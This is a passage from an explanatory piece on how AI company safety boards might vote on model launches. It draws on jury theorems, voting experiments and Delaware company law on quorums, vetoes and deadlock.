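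The problem can arise under a simple majority too. If three of five votes are enough at a cost ratio of 20, the vote of a member with reassuring evidence decides the outcome only when the others split two to two. Her approval would then produce a 3–2 vote, with odds of only 9 to 1, short of the 20 to 1 needed, so she should vote against. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich proved that, in general, honest voting is rational under an equal-vote threshold only if that threshold is the best one for the group. Choosing the right threshold therefore both balances the mistakes and removes the reason to vote tactically.

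Members who differ in skill may still have a reason to vote without regard to what they believe. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich imagine a three-member committee with one infallible expert and two weaker members. The weaker members could guarantee a correct decision if one always voted yes and the other always voted no, which would leave the decision to the expert.

If members vote tactically, a board that records dissent can still fail to record their doubts. The minutes might show a 5–0 approval even though one member thought the evidence pointed to danger. Asking members to write down their assessments before the vote would preserve that information.

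### What changes when members talk first

Real boards discuss a launch before they vote. Coughlan's *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) extends the jury model to include either communication before the vote or the possibility of a mistrial. It identifies conditions under which jurors vote honestly, and finds that unanimity produces fewer errors than any other rule under those conditions.

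Communication works because it lets members pool their evidence. Suppose the five members all answer a straw poll truthfully, and all consider approving an unsafe system 20 times as bad as rejecting a safe one. If the poll comes out 4–1 in favor of safety, everyone knows that the odds of safety are 51 to 1, so they all vote to approve, including the member with worrying evidence. If it comes out 3–2, the odds are below 20 to 1 and they all vote against. The official threshold no longer affects the result, because the vote is unanimous either way.

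If a jury must be unanimous either to convict or to acquit, one juror who disagrees causes a mistrial and a new trial instead of an acquittal. A board could likewise order more tests whenever its members disagreed. A worried member's vote would then matter both when the other four approved and when the other four rejected, so she could no longer assume that everyone else had seen good news. This rule would slow launches, because the members in the five-member example would agree at the first vote only about 17 percent of the time.

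Gerardi and Yariv (2006), in *Deliberative Voting*, allowed any form of discussion and any mix of preferences. They proved that every threshold short of unanimity makes the same set of outcomes possible, while unanimity makes only a smaller set possible. In their proof, the members agree on a decision during the discussion and then all vote for it. Under any threshold short of unanimity, one member voting against all the others can't change the result, so no member has a reason to do so.

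The equivalence concerns which outcomes are possible, so a board might still reach different ones under different rules. *Deliberation and Voting Rules* points out that the proof depends on everyone voting the same way, including members who may dislike the decision. Gerardi and Yariv reply that, under fairly weak conditions, the result holds even if members never use a strategy that is sometimes worse and never better than another. But members with strong objections often vote against the majority, particularly if the board will publish their reasons.

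Talking helps less when members disagree about how much risk to accept. *Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty and Voting Rules* (Austen-Smith and Feddersen, 2005) explains that Coughlan's straw poll fails if members' attitudes differ and are publicly known, because some members will misreport what they have seen. The paper then examines the case where those attitudes are private.

Their example, adapted from a jury to a launch decision, has a board of three. A cautious member wants to launch only if all three have reassuring evidence, and a permissive one wants to launch if at least one does. If a launch requires a unanimous vote, a permissive member with worrying evidence has reason to claim that it is reassuring. The lie can change the result only by persuading a cautious colleague, which happens only if both colleagues reported reassuring evidence, and in that case the permissive member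 wants the launch. If they reported worrying evidence instead, she can still veto the launch, so she risks nothing by lying.

Under simple majority, the lie can backfire if both colleagues are permissive and have worrying evidence. Her false report would then persuade them to launch a model that all three would have rejected if she had been honest, and she could not stop them. If half of all launches are safe and members' evidence is 70 percent reliable, everyone tells the truth as long as each colleague's chance of being cautious is between 43 and 57 percent. With 90 percent reliability, that range widens to between 26 and 74 percent.

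Austen-Smith and Feddersen conclude that unanimity is "uniquely bad" at encouraging members to share information, and that requiring members to declare their biases before a debate can discourage honesty. An AI board still has reason to keep its conflict-of-interest declarations, which are meant to identify members who might put their own gain first. The argument depends on members being able to lie undetected. The results reverse in a later extension of the model that lets members support their statements with verifiable evidence. The extension is a better fit when members present test results that colleagues can inspect, and the original when they rely on an expert's intuition about an AI system.

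### Majority rule with an explicit veto

Under unanimity, members have to use the same "no" vote to report mildly worrying evidence and to reject a launch they would find unacceptable whatever the others knew. Any "no" vote blocks the launch, so a member with mild doubts has to either block it or conceal her doubts.

*Get Rid of Unanimity Rule* (Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe, 2018) proposes a rule under which each member can vote yes, vote no, or cast a veto. The motion passes if a majority votes yes and nobody vetoes it. Members with the same goals can use ordinary votes to pool their evidence because a single "no" does not defeat the motion, as it would under unanimity. A member whom the motion would harm can still veto it. In the model, this rule is at least as good for every member as the usual forms of unanimity, and better for some.

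Bouton and colleagues describe a tension between combining information and protecting minorities. Simple majority rule combines information well but lets the majority harm the rest, while unanimity protects everyone but discourages honest votes. Mapping Ignorance's *Majority with veto rule versus unanimity* (2018) lists NATO and the South American trade bloc Mercosur among the bodies that still decide by unanimity or consensus. It argues that members should be willing to switch to majority rule with a veto, since none would lose the power to block decisions.

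An AI safety board doesn't quite fit the model, because the people whom a launch might harm are mostly not members. The veto would instead be for a member with unusually strong evidence. Suppose four members of a five-member board find an AI system's test results reassuring, and the fifth finds them slightly worrying. She can vote no, and the system launches on a 4–1 vote. If she has learned that staff altered a test, she can veto the launch. The rule would let the board distinguish between these two objections, which would count the same in an ordinary vote.

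Like unanimity, the veto would let one captured or stubborn member stop every launch. Requiring written reasons would make casual vetoes harder, though Bouton and colleagues' result doesn't depend on this requirement. The veto belongs only in approval votes, because in a halt vote one ally of the company's executives could block every halt.

### The cost of reaching agreement

Members may disagree because they have different interests, in which case no amount of evidence will lead them to agree. *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), by the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, analyzes this problem by imagining someone who chooses a voting rule without knowing which side they will be on in future votes. That person faces two kinds of cost. External costs, the harm from decisions that others make over their objection, fall as the threshold rises and reach zero at unanimity, where each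 person can block anything harmful. Decision costs, the time and effort of reaching an agreement, rise with the threshold, most steeply near unanimity.

The steep rise comes from hold-outs, members who demand too much in return for their votes. On a nine-member board that needs five votes, 126 different groups of five could pass a motion, so a hold-out is easy to replace. There are 36 possible groups if the motion needs seven votes, and nine if it needs eight. Under unanimity there is only one, so every member can demand a concession.

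The best threshold minimizes the sum of the two costs. Buchanan and Tullock saw no reason why this should usually be a simple majority. A decision that could seriously harm the losing side justifies a higher threshold than a routine one, which supports the proposals by Forethought and Hastings-Woodhouse to set different thresholds for different decisions.

For an AI board, however, unanimity would not reduce the external costs of a launch to zero, because many of them fall on members of the public, who have no vote. Nine directors who all profit from a release could agree to it quickly and with little bargaining. The theory also works best when doing nothing harms nobody, which is not true of a halt vote.

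### Deadlock without disagreement

A board can fail to act even when all of its members think acting would be an improvement. *Deadlock on the Board* (Donaldson, Malenko and Piacentino, 2020) explains how, using a model of company directors who make a series of decisions. Once directors adopt a policy, it stays in place until they agree to replace it. A director may therefore reject an improvement today because adopting it would make a better one harder to get later.

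For example, two directors must both agree to any change in their company's safety policy, and both consider the current policy worthless. They could now adopt policy A, which is worth one point per quarter to the first director and three to the second. Policy B, worth three to the first director and one to the second, has a 50 percent chance of becoming available next quarter. If it becomes available, the second director will block it if they have already adopted A, but otherwise she will accept it because it is better than the current policy.

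Suppose both directors will serve for ten more quarters, and they can adopt A only now and B only next quarter. Accepting A gives the first director ten points. Rejecting it gives him a 50 percent chance of 27 points, or 13.5 on average, so he rejects it. Half the time, B never becomes available, and the company keeps a policy that both directors consider worthless. If they had only two quarters left, accepting A would give him two points and rejecting it would give him only 1.5 on average, so he would accept it.

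The example also shows why Donaldson and colleagues find that long terms and diversity among directors can make deadlock worse. According to ECGI's *Deadlock on the Board*, a summary of the research, a board whose directors have opposite biases may adopt no policies at all instead of balanced ones. Columbia Business School, where one of the researchers described the work, gives the ride-hailing company Uber as an example. Uber went for months without a chief executive in the summer of 2017, although everyone seemed to agree that any of the alternatives would be better than having none.

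In the model, a chief executive may favor directors who are unbiased, or even biased against him, because a divided board is more likely to deadlock over replacing him. The same tactic could work on a safety board that must pass a motion to halt a launch. Executives wouldn't need a majority of allies if they could appoint critics who would never agree on what to do. Counting each side's supporters would not reveal this form of capture.

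A safety board could reduce the incentive to block by giving its decisions expiry dates. If a limited release or a new testing rule lapsed after three months, a director could accept it without giving colleagues a permanent veto over something better. The usual default would apply once the decision lapsed, so the board would have to make sure that default was tolerable. Expiry would not help with an irreversible launch, such as the release of a model's weights.

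### Assumptions that an AI board would break

The models produce precise thresholds only because their inputs are assumed. Nobody knows how often members of an AI board are right about a launch, since there have been few such votes and an AI system may cause harm long after its release. The best approval threshold depends heavily on this accuracy. In the five-member example with a cost ratio of 20, it is five votes if members are right 60 percent of the time, four votes at 70 percent and three votes at 90 percent.

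The cost ratio is at least as uncertain, and members are likely to disagree about it. One might compare a harmful launch to a costly product recall, which would justify a simple majority, while another might think it could kill thousands of people. If members vote according to their own ratios, a "no" could reflect evidence of harm or a low tolerance for risk, so the board can't simply count votes as evidence. It could ask members to state separately how likely they think serious harm is and how much risk they would accept.

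Most of the mathematical models also assume only two options and a single round of voting. An AI board can approve a limited release, demand further safeguards, or postpone its decision, and the company can resubmit the same AI model. Under the four-vote rule in the example, an unsafe model has a 3.1 percent chance of approval at each attempt. If the company submitted it five times unchanged, and members judged it afresh and independently each time, it would have a 14.5 percent chance of passing at least once. Under a three-vote rule, the chance would be 59 percent. A board that allows resubmissions should therefore require the company to show what has changed.

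The voting rule could also affect which models the board sees. In the example, 20 percent of proposed launches are unsafe whatever the threshold. A company facing a strict board might test its models more thoroughly before submitting them, which would lower that figure, or it might describe a major launch as a minor update to avoid a vote. It might also select the evidence that members receive, which would mislead them all in the same direction. In Condorcet's model, nobody with a stake in the verdict chooses what the jurors see.

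## What laboratory experiments found

In a laboratory, researchers can set the right answer in advance and count how often groups reach it under each voting rule, which nobody can do for a real launch. The usual task uses two jars, one with more blue balls than the other. A computer secretly picks one jar at random. Each member of a group privately sees one ball from that jar, and the group then votes on which jar it is. The jar represents the truth about an AI model, and each ball represents one member's evidence.

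### Voting without discussion

Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000) used this task in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, with groups of three or six that decided by majority or unanimously. Members voted tactically under unanimity, as the theory predicted. But unanimity led to fewer wrongful convictions than majority rule, whereas the theory implied it would lead to more.

*Unanimous Rules in the Laboratory* (Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe, 2016), a larger experiment, helps to explain why. In it, 864 students in Bonn voted in groups of nine without talking to each other. Each group chose between keeping the status quo (red) and adopting a change (blue), much as a board votes on whether to approve a launch. Some groups needed a simple majority to adopt the change, some needed unanimity, and others used majority rule with an explicit veto, under which a member can either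 veto the motion or vote no without blocking it. Everyone in a group earned the same amount, which was higher if the group chose correctly.

The researchers also varied the evidence. In the first setting, a ball matched the color of its jar 70 percent of the time. In the second, 99 percent of the balls in the blue jar were blue, but so were 70 percent of those in the red jar. A red ball was therefore rare but very strong evidence for the red jar. One member's red ball multiplied the odds in favor of the red jar by 30, while eight colleagues' blue balls together multiplied the odds in favor of the blue jar by only about 16.

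The table gives the share of rounds in which groups chose the wrong jar, with the prediction for tactical voters in parentheses.

| Rule | Every ball equally informative | Red ball a rare, strong warning |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 12.3% (9.9%) | 29.3% (24.2%) |
| Unanimity | 38.3% (34.0%) | 10.0% (6.3%) |
| Majority with veto | 12.7% (9.9%) | 13.3% (6.3%) |

In the first setting, simple majority came close to the error rate that Condorcet's theorem predicts, and unanimity's error rate was about three times as high. In the second setting, unanimity did better than simple majority, because under majority rule the members with blue balls could outvote the one or two who had seen the warning. The veto rule did well in both settings. It did slightly worse than unanimity in the second, but the difference was not statistically significant.

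Under unanimity in the first setting, almost all of the groups' mistakes were failures to adopt the change when they should have. Groups almost never adopted it when most of the nine balls were red. When five were blue and four red, they adopted it only 4 percent of the time, although the evidence slightly favored it. Members who saw a red ball blocked the change 47 percent of the time, while the equilibrium strategy for tactical voters was to block it only 23 percent of the time. If members had followed that strategy exactly, groups would have wrongly adopted the change in about 20 percent of the rounds with a red jar, twice the rate under simple majority.

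For an AI board, this makes unanimity look better than its overall error rate implies. The experiment treated both kinds of mistake as equally bad. By a rough calculation from the reported behavior, unanimity would have beaten simple majority if wrongly adopting a change had been more than about six times as bad as wrongly rejecting one, assuming that members kept voting the same way. A company that considers an unsafe launch 20 times as bad as a needless delay is well past that point. But the experiment doesn't show that unanimity is best, because Bouton and colleagues tested no threshold between five votes and nine. For that company, if a launch is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, Nitzan and Paroush's formula gives a threshold of seven.

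Unanimity also gave more weight to careless or eccentric votes. Members who saw a blue ball, and so had no reason to object, blocked the change 7.8 percent of the time. If such votes were spread evenly, a group of nine members who had all seen blue balls would still fail to adopt the change about half the time. When members saw a red ball, 31 percent of them always blocked the change and 41 percent never did. Under unanimity, a board's decisions could therefore depend heavily on which of these people sat on it.

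Most people used the veto sparingly. In the first setting, where a red ball was only mild evidence, 91 percent of those who had a veto never cast one in the second half, after they had practiced. This is reassuring for a board that worries about members vetoing every launch they have doubts about. But these students had no stake in either color, so we can learn little from them about how an executive's ally, or someone opposed to all new models, would use a veto.

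Changing the labels on the votes also affected the results, even though the rule stayed mathematically identical. Bouton and colleagues gave some groups a version in which members could choose blue, red or abstain. A single vote for red now blocked the change, and an abstention did what an ordinary vote for red had done before. The results apparently differed because some people press the button that matches their ball. In the journal version, Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe (2017) used this effect to study how the rule performs when some members are less sophisticated. A board that adopts the rule should keep "no" for the ordinary vote and call the blocking vote a veto, so that nobody stops a launch by accident.

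The students also had advantages that board members lack. They played 50 rounds in about 45 minutes, and after each round they learned which jar the computer had picked. A board might vote on a few launches a year and wait much longer to learn whether it was right, if it ever finds out. On the other hand, the students earned only about €13 on average, so they had little reason to think hard about a difficult case.

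### What discussion changes

Goeree and Yariv (2011), in *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation*, compared simple majority, a two-thirds majority and unanimity, with and without discussion. The rules led to clearly different decisions when members voted without discussion, but most of the difference disappeared when members could exchange messages freely first. Groups also made better decisions under every rule after discussion. Members generally shared their private evidence truthfully with the whole group. Discussion helped even in groups whose members had partly conflicting interests.

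This is good evidence for the theoretical argument that the threshold matters less once members pool what they know. It also means the large gap between unanimity and majority rule in Bonn probably overstates the difference on a board whose members meet and talk.

But the messages were free. When members have to pay to communicate, differences between the rules return, because people keep talking under unanimity and talk less under other rules. A board asked to approve a model two days before its launch is in a similar position, since discussion uses up scarce time. The choice of threshold may therefore matter most when a company leaves the board little time.

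The best-known experiment with longer discussions is reported in *Inside the Jury* (1983), by psychologists Reid Hastie, Steven Penrod and Nancy Pennington. They had mock juries of twelve watch a reenacted murder trial and reach a verdict. Some juries needed all twelve votes, some ten and some eight. The participants came from real jury pools, and the case gave them far more to discuss than the color of a ball.

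Juries that needed unanimity deliberated longer and were more likely to end without a verdict. Juries with lower thresholds tended to vote earlier and to stop soon after they had enough votes. People in small factions also spoke less under those rules. Under unanimity, the majority has to answer the jurors who disagree. But if eight of twelve votes are enough and eight jurors agree, the other four can affect the verdict only by changing someone's mind, and the majority has little reason to wait while they try.

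These results can be consistent with Goeree and Yariv's, despite the apparent conflict, because the two experiments measured different things. A group can reach the same decision under two rules but discuss it less thoroughly under one of them. For an AI board, thorough discussion has some value even if it doesn't change the vote, because it can reveal safeguards a launch should include or problems to look for afterwards.

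A board could get this benefit without requiring unanimity. For example, it could require six votes out of nine but forbid a final vote until every member who objects has explained why and received an answer. The mock juries had no such rule, so the experiment doesn't show how well it would work. A majority could listen politely and then vote as it had already intended. But the rule would stop the majority from ending the meeting before objectors have spoken, which is the most direct way they can be silenced under a low threshold.

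Mock jurors also had no reason to stall. On a board, a member who prefers the default outcome gains from prolonging the argument.

### Does unanimity slow decisions down?

The mock juries suggest that it does. Economists Alan Blinder and John Morgan also tested the question and did not find the same result. They had expected to, partly because of Blinder's experience as vice chairman of the US Federal Reserve, where a committee sets interest rates.

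Blinder and Morgan (2000), in *Are Two Heads Better Than One?*, had groups of five students watch a computer draw balls from an urn that began with equal numbers of red and blue. At some point during the first ten draws, the mix changed to 70 percent of one color. The group had to say which color had become more common, and it could ask for up to 40 draws before answering. It earned 60 points for a correct answer and lost one point for every draw between the change and its answer, whether it answered late or early. The task resembles deciding when to stop testing a model, since waiting brings better evidence but also has a downside.

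Twenty groups played 30 rounds under majority rule and 30 under unanimity, in varying order. They also played as individuals:

| | Average delay after the change | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 6.40 draws | 84.3% |
| Groups, majority rule | 6.85 draws | 89.2% |
| Groups, unanimity | 6.34 draws | 89.5% |

Groups were more accurate than individuals without needing noticeably more evidence, and requiring unanimity did not make them wait longer. Their average wait was slightly shorter under unanimity, though Blinder and Morgan do not treat this as a real advantage.

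They then repeated the comparison with a simulated economy, in which students set interest rates to keep inflation and unemployment near their targets. Groups reacted to a change in the economy after 2.30 simulated quarters on average and individuals after 2.45, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Again the voting rule made practically no difference. According to the abstract of the published article, *Are two heads better than one?*, simple theories in which the group follows its average, median or best player do not explain the results. This suggests that the discussion itself helped.

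The experiment measured delay in draws or simulated quarters, which is its main limitation for a board with a launch date. Blinder and Morgan kept no systematic record of clock time, though they were "quite certain" that groups took longer than individuals. Groups in their experiment didn't demand more evidence under unanimity, but the mock juries show that people can take longer to discuss evidence they already have.

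Blinder and Morgan report that an observer who hadn't heard the instructions would have struggled to tell which rule a group was using. One student said her group had unanimously agreed to decide by majority vote. Once three or four students agreed, the others almost always went along immediately. The researchers suggest this may have been due to peer pressure or a desire to cooperate.

The students lost little by giving way. All five saw the same draws and received the same score, so a student who disagreed had no evidence that the others lacked and might well have been wrong. If a member of an AI board gives way just as quickly, the board may miss important evidence that only she has.

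Blinder and Morgan later varied the size and leadership of the groups in *Leadership in Groups*. Groups of eight did only very slightly better than groups of four, and groups with a designated leader did no better than groups without one. The study also reproduced the main Princeton results, at least qualitatively. The findings give a company little reason to expect a larger board or a stronger chair to improve its decisions when everyone sees the same data. A larger board might still help if the extra members brought evidence the others lacked.

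### When members want different things

Bargaining experiments led to the opposite conclusion about unanimity and speed. *Decision costs in legislative bargaining* (Miller and Vanberg, 2013) tested Buchanan and Tullock's argument that a unanimity rule encourages people to hold out for concessions. Groups of three at the University of Oxford had £20 to divide. In each round, a computer picked one person to propose a split, and all three voted on it. If the proposal failed, the money shrank by a tenth and another round began. Passing a proposal took two votes in some groups and all three in others.

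Standard theory predicts that the first proposal will pass under either rule, because waiting only shrinks the total. With majority rule, the first proposer should offer about £6 to one other person, keep £14 and give the third person nothing. With unanimity, the proposer should offer about £6 to each of the others and keep £8.

People did not behave that way. Under unanimity, individuals were more likely to reject an offer, and groups lost more money to delay. Groups also divided the money more equally, and everyone received something.

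Unanimity therefore slows bargaining in two ways. It requires more people to accept a proposal, and the power to block makes each of them more demanding. Miller and Vanberg found both effects in their data. As an invented example, suppose two people receive an offer and each has an 80 percent chance of accepting it. Under majority rule, the proposer needs only one of them, so the proposal passes 96 percent of the time. Under unanimity, the proposer needs both, so it passes 64 percent of the time. If the power to block also lowers each person's chance of accepting to 70 percent, the proposal passes only 49 percent of the time.

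*Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining* (Miller and Vanberg, 2014) found that proposals failed more often in larger groups under both majority rule and unanimity. Unanimity caused more delay than majority rule in small and large groups, but the gap was no wider in the larger ones. In another experiment, *Legislative bargaining with costly communication*, each second of talking raised the chance that the game would end before anyone could make a proposal, but groups under unanimity still talked longer than groups under majority rule.

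The two sets of experiments are consistent because unanimity causes little trouble when members are trying to answer a shared question and much more when they are dividing something. Blinder and Morgan's students all wanted the correct color, and a student who gave in lost nothing if the group was right. In the bargaining experiments, each extra pound for one person left less for the others, so a person could gain by refusing an offer.

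An AI board both judges facts and bargains. Whether a model can help someone build a weapon is a question of fact, and members who disagree about it may be able to settle it by looking at more test results. Deciding how much risk is acceptable, or how much a delay should cost the company, is closer to bargaining. For example, a member might agree to a launch only if the company funds her preferred safety project. The experiments suggest that a high threshold would cause less delay if the board voted on the facts separately and didn't allow members to trade their votes for unrelated concessions.

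Laboratory experiments also give a reason for caution about vetoes. Miller and Vanberg describe an experiment by Kagel and colleagues (2010) in which one member of a three-person group could block any division of the money. That person got a larger share, and the group took longer to agree. Bouton and colleagues found no such problem because nobody in their groups could gain privately from a veto. An AI company can't assume the same of its board members, particularly if some hold shares in the company or work for a competitor.

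The cost of delay also affects bargaining. In an experiment by Fréchette and colleagues (2005), also described by Miller and Vanberg, first proposals were more likely to fail when the money did not shrink between rounds. Shrinking the money gives people a reason to settle, but in these games it reduces the total available to everyone. On a board, a late launch hurts a company's executives much more than it hurts an independent member who is paid the same either way, so the independent member can more easily wait when a launch needs the board's approval.

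Delay is sometimes worthwhile. *Bargaining in the Shadow of Uncertainty* distinguishes between delaying when waiting has no benefit and agreeing too early when waiting has large benefits. It cites a theoretical result by Eraslan and Merlo (2002) that majority rule can lead to premature agreement but unanimity does not. A majority may settle now, even though waiting would increase the total to be shared, because its members fear being left out of the next deal. For example, five board members who have agreed on terms for a launch might vote to release the model at once rather than wait for another month of testing, because a new result could split their coalition.

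### Evidence that only one member has

In the experiments so far, each member's evidence was a single ball or a sequence that everyone could see. On a real board, an engineer may know about a failed test and a lawyer about a complaint, and neither fact may seem serious alone. Psychologists study this problem with a "hidden profile", a task in which the facts everyone has point to the wrong answer, and the group can find the right one only by combining what its members know separately.

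Suppose all three members of a board know the same five reassuring facts about a model, and each also knows two worrying facts that the others don't. Each member sees five reasons to launch and two to wait, but the board as a whole has five reasons to launch and six to wait. If the members share only their opinions before voting, they will approve the launch unanimously, which satisfies any voting threshold.

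In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) gave such a task to 135 groups of three, who had to choose the best of four job candidates. The researchers grouped people by the candidate each preferred before the discussion. When all three preferred the same wrong candidate, the group hardly ever found the right one. Groups that began with a disagreement succeeded significantly more often, even when every member's first choice was wrong. They did better still when one member had initially preferred the right candidate.

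Disagreement helped mainly because it made people discuss the candidates more intensively, and to a lesser extent because it made the discussion less biased toward facts everyone already knew and candidates they already preferred. A dissenter can therefore improve a decision without being right, because colleagues have to explain themselves and may mention something nobody else had heard. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues note that an earlier study by Stasser and Titus (1985), who introduced the hidden-profile task, found no benefit from conflict.

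The experiment is another reason for a board to collect written assessments before members meet, so that early agreement can't hide a difference of opinion. Even when all the assessments agree, the chair should ask what each person knows that the others may not, because the groups that agreed from the start were the ones that failed.

Most of the evidence on voting and discussion comes from students or jurors, who might handle information less carefully than experienced directors. Coffeng, van Steenbergen and colleagues (2021), in *Quality of group decisions by board members*, gave board members a hidden-profile task, in which researchers make sure that the group as a whole has every fact it needs. An AI company's board may lack some of those facts, because the company decides which test results the board receives. If the company leaves one out, even experienced members can't recover it through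 discussion. Dissent would help in that case only if it led the board to demand more evidence or commission its own tests.

### Sincere dissent and appointed critics

If disagreement improves decisions, a board whose members all agree might ask one of them to play devil's advocate. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues tested whether this works as well as having someone who really disagrees.

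Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes an experiment in which participants considered how much compensation to award in a legal case. Each learned that two other people also preferred a low amount, while a third either agreed or argued for a high amount. Some participants believed this dissenter was sincere, while others knew that the experimenter had assigned the role. The other people's arguments were preprogrammed, and the dissenter's were identical in both cases, so any difference between the two cases had to come from what participants believed about the dissenter's sincerity.

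Afterwards, participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a devil's advocate tended to list thoughts that supported their original view instead of exploring other possibilities. This makes sense because people don't have to consider whether a colleague who is only playing a part might be right.

One possible explanation was that participants didn't know what the devil's advocate really believed. In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) tested this by comparing a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose real opinion was unknown, one who privately agreed with the assigned position, and one who privately disagreed with it. They measured participants' solutions as well as their thoughts. The sincere dissenter stimulated better results than any of the three, including the advocate who privately agreed with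 the assigned position.

Preprogrammed arguments allow a controlled comparison, but they leave out much of what happens in a meeting. A live devil's advocate can ask follow-up questions, request documents and refuse to accept a vague answer. A sincere dissenter can annoy colleagues, who may stop listening to her over months of meetings. The experiment could not measure either effect because participants never argued with a real opponent.

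Appointing a critic can still have advantages over another formal procedure. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro had 25 groups work on a complicated planning task. Some used a devil's advocate, who criticizes a plan, and others used dialectical inquiry, in which people develop a second plan from opposite assumptions and debate both. Groups with a devil's advocate based their plans on better assumptions but took longer to produce them. A board could therefore assign a critic to examine the assumptions in a company's safety case, provided the critic starts early enough to influence the board's decision.

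A board can get sincere dissent more reliably by appointing people who already disagree about how dangerous AI models are and what counts as good evidence of safety. They don't need opposing financial interests, which would bring back the hold-outs seen in the bargaining experiments. The company would also have to protect them from losing their seats for objecting. If members learn that critics are not reappointed, they will soon object only when they are assigned to.

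## What company law and boardroom records show

Researchers can choose any voting rule for a laboratory experiment, but the law limits how company directors may vote. Directors who object also risk losing more than the few euros at stake in an experiment. About two thirds of listed American companies have incorporated in Delaware, according to Open Casebook's *The Delaware General Corporation Law*, and so have Anthropic and OpenAI. Delaware law therefore applies when their directors vote on a launch, either as a full board or as a safety committee.

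### Which rules a company can change

The table lists the main voting rules in the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*. None covers a board of outside advisers, whose rules come from its own charter or its contract with the company.

| | Full board | Committee of directors |
|---|---|---|
| Default quorum | Majority of all seats | Majority of the directors then serving on it |
| Lowest quorum allowed | One third of all seats | One third of the directors then serving on it |
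| Votes needed | Majority of those present, or more if the company's rules require it | The same |
| Acting without a meeting | Every member must consent in writing or electronically | The same |
| Directors with extra votes | Only if the company's charter provides for them | Extra votes carry over from the board, unless the charter or bylaws say otherwise |

The statute lets a company raise the number of votes needed but does not provide for lowering it. A rule that any four of nine directors could halt a launch would therefore not work as an ordinary vote of the full board. The company could get much the same result by requiring six of nine votes to approve a launch. It could also give a committee the power to halt a launch. A committee can consist of a single director and hold nearly all of the board's powers. Delaware law therefore allows something close to the one-person halt that Hastings-Woodhouse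 proposes, if that person is a director.

The same flexibility can help a faction. On a three-member committee with the lowest quorum allowed, one member can hold a valid meeting alone and approve a launch.

How easily a higher threshold can be removed also depends on where the company writes it down. The Delaware Code lets a company put one in its charter, the founding document it files with the state, and stockholders normally have to approve changes to a charter. A company can put the threshold in its bylaws instead, but many boards can amend those themselves. Unless the bylaws prevent it, five of nine directors could then repeal a six-vote rule and approve the launch by simple majority. A committee's threshold may exist only in a board resolution, which a later resolution could presumably replace.

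Corporations without stock, a form many nonprofits use, have more freedom. Their charters can set a quorum below one third or replace most of these rules.

Outside advisory boards have the most freedom over their voting rules. Such a board could let four of nine members call a halt, or give a visiting expert a vote, neither of which fits a committee of directors. It could also adopt the proxy voting that Schuett and colleagues suggest for members who are ill. Delaware directors cannot vote by proxy because, as the Court of Chancery explains, a director's colleagues are entitled to that director's own judgment.

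A company can ignore its outside advisers unless its charter or a contract makes their vote binding. A Delaware charter can transfer some of the directors' powers to other people, so an outside board's vote can be made binding. Without such a clause, the directors may rely in good faith on advice from experts they have chosen with reasonable care, but they still make the decision.

### A board with one director left

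*Applied Energetics, Inc. v. Farley* concerns a sole remaining director who issued himself 25 million shares after resignations left the board below its quorum. In 2012 the company, a struggling maker of defense technology, cut its board from six seats to three to save money. One director resigned in 2015. Another, John Levy, wanted to close the company and resigned in February 2016 after opposing a plan by the remaining director, George Farley, to revive it. Five days later Farley signed a document as "the sole member of the Board", granting himself most of the 25 million shares.

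Farley's side argued that he didn't need a meeting because he was the only director, so his written consent was unanimous. The Delaware Court of Chancery rejected this. Written consent must be unanimous, but enough directors must still sign to form a quorum at a meeting, which on this board meant two. The court reasoned that boards meet so that members can persuade one another, and that written consent is for cases where everyone already agrees.

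Farley's one lawful option was to fill the empty seats. Directors still in office can do this when too few remain for a quorum, even if only one is left. Farley asked at least six people to join the board, but all declined.

Farley's lawyers also argued that the company had implicitly lowered its quorum to one third, but the court found no good evidence of this. On a three-seat board, that quorum would have let Farley hold a valid meeting by himself. Stockholders could still have sued him for disloyalty, but not for acting without a quorum.

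The court cited an older case in which empty seats counted when setting the quorum. The Belle Isle Corporation had ten board seats but only seven directors, four of whom met in 1944 and issued new shares. Four was a majority of the directors, but the quorum was six, a majority of all ten seats, so the share issue was invalid. An AI company that enlarges its board and is slow to fill the new seats could make the same mistake.

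For years, nobody noticed the problem at Applied Energetics. Two law firms helped with Farley's share issues without questioning his authority, and nobody raised it in a 2017 stockholder lawsuit, the 2018 campaign that removed him or the company's first complaint against him. The court ruled in August 2020, more than four years after he signed, and said it could still validate his actions retroactively. Because a court can cancel shares after four years but can't undo the release of a model, an AI company should have someone confirm that a quorum is present before the board votes, and make the release depend on that confirmation.

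If the board has to vote to halt a launch, a missing quorum is more dangerous, because the launch goes ahead while the remaining directors fill the vacancies. Delaware law offers a partial model. In an emergency, directors can adopt bylaws under which those who attend a meeting count as a quorum, however few they are. An AI company could similarly let whichever safety board members can be reached order a short halt, which would expire unless a full quorum renewed it.

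### Ties, walkouts and deadlock

A Delaware charter can prevent ties by giving the chair a second vote. On a board of six, this turns a three-to-three split into a four-to-three vote. On a board of five, it brings the total to six votes, so a motion needs four to pass, and the chair and one ally can block a motion that the other three directors support. A company with an odd number of directors should therefore let the chair cast the extra vote only when there is a tie.

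Directors who expect to lose may stay away to deny the board a quorum. Bylaws can counter this on a committee by letting the members who attend, even if they are too few for a quorum, unanimously appoint another director in place of an absent or disqualified one. The board can also name alternates in advance, which is safer because members who choose a substitute on the day can pick someone who agrees with them.

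The law also forbids the opposite tactic of meeting without telling opponents. Every director is entitled to notice of a special meeting, and a court can cancel what the board does at a secret one. Under the Delaware Code, a director who attends a meeting gives up the right to complain about lack of notice, unless she came specifically to object to it.

If the directors are deadlocked, a stockholder can ask the Court of Chancery to appoint a custodian, an outsider who takes charge so that the company can keep operating. The directors must be unable to reach the required vote, the business must be suffering or facing irreparable injury as a result, and the stockholders must be unable to end the deadlock themselves. The law firm Morris James describes such a request at a company whose six directors had split three to three over a proposed deal and the chief executive's future.

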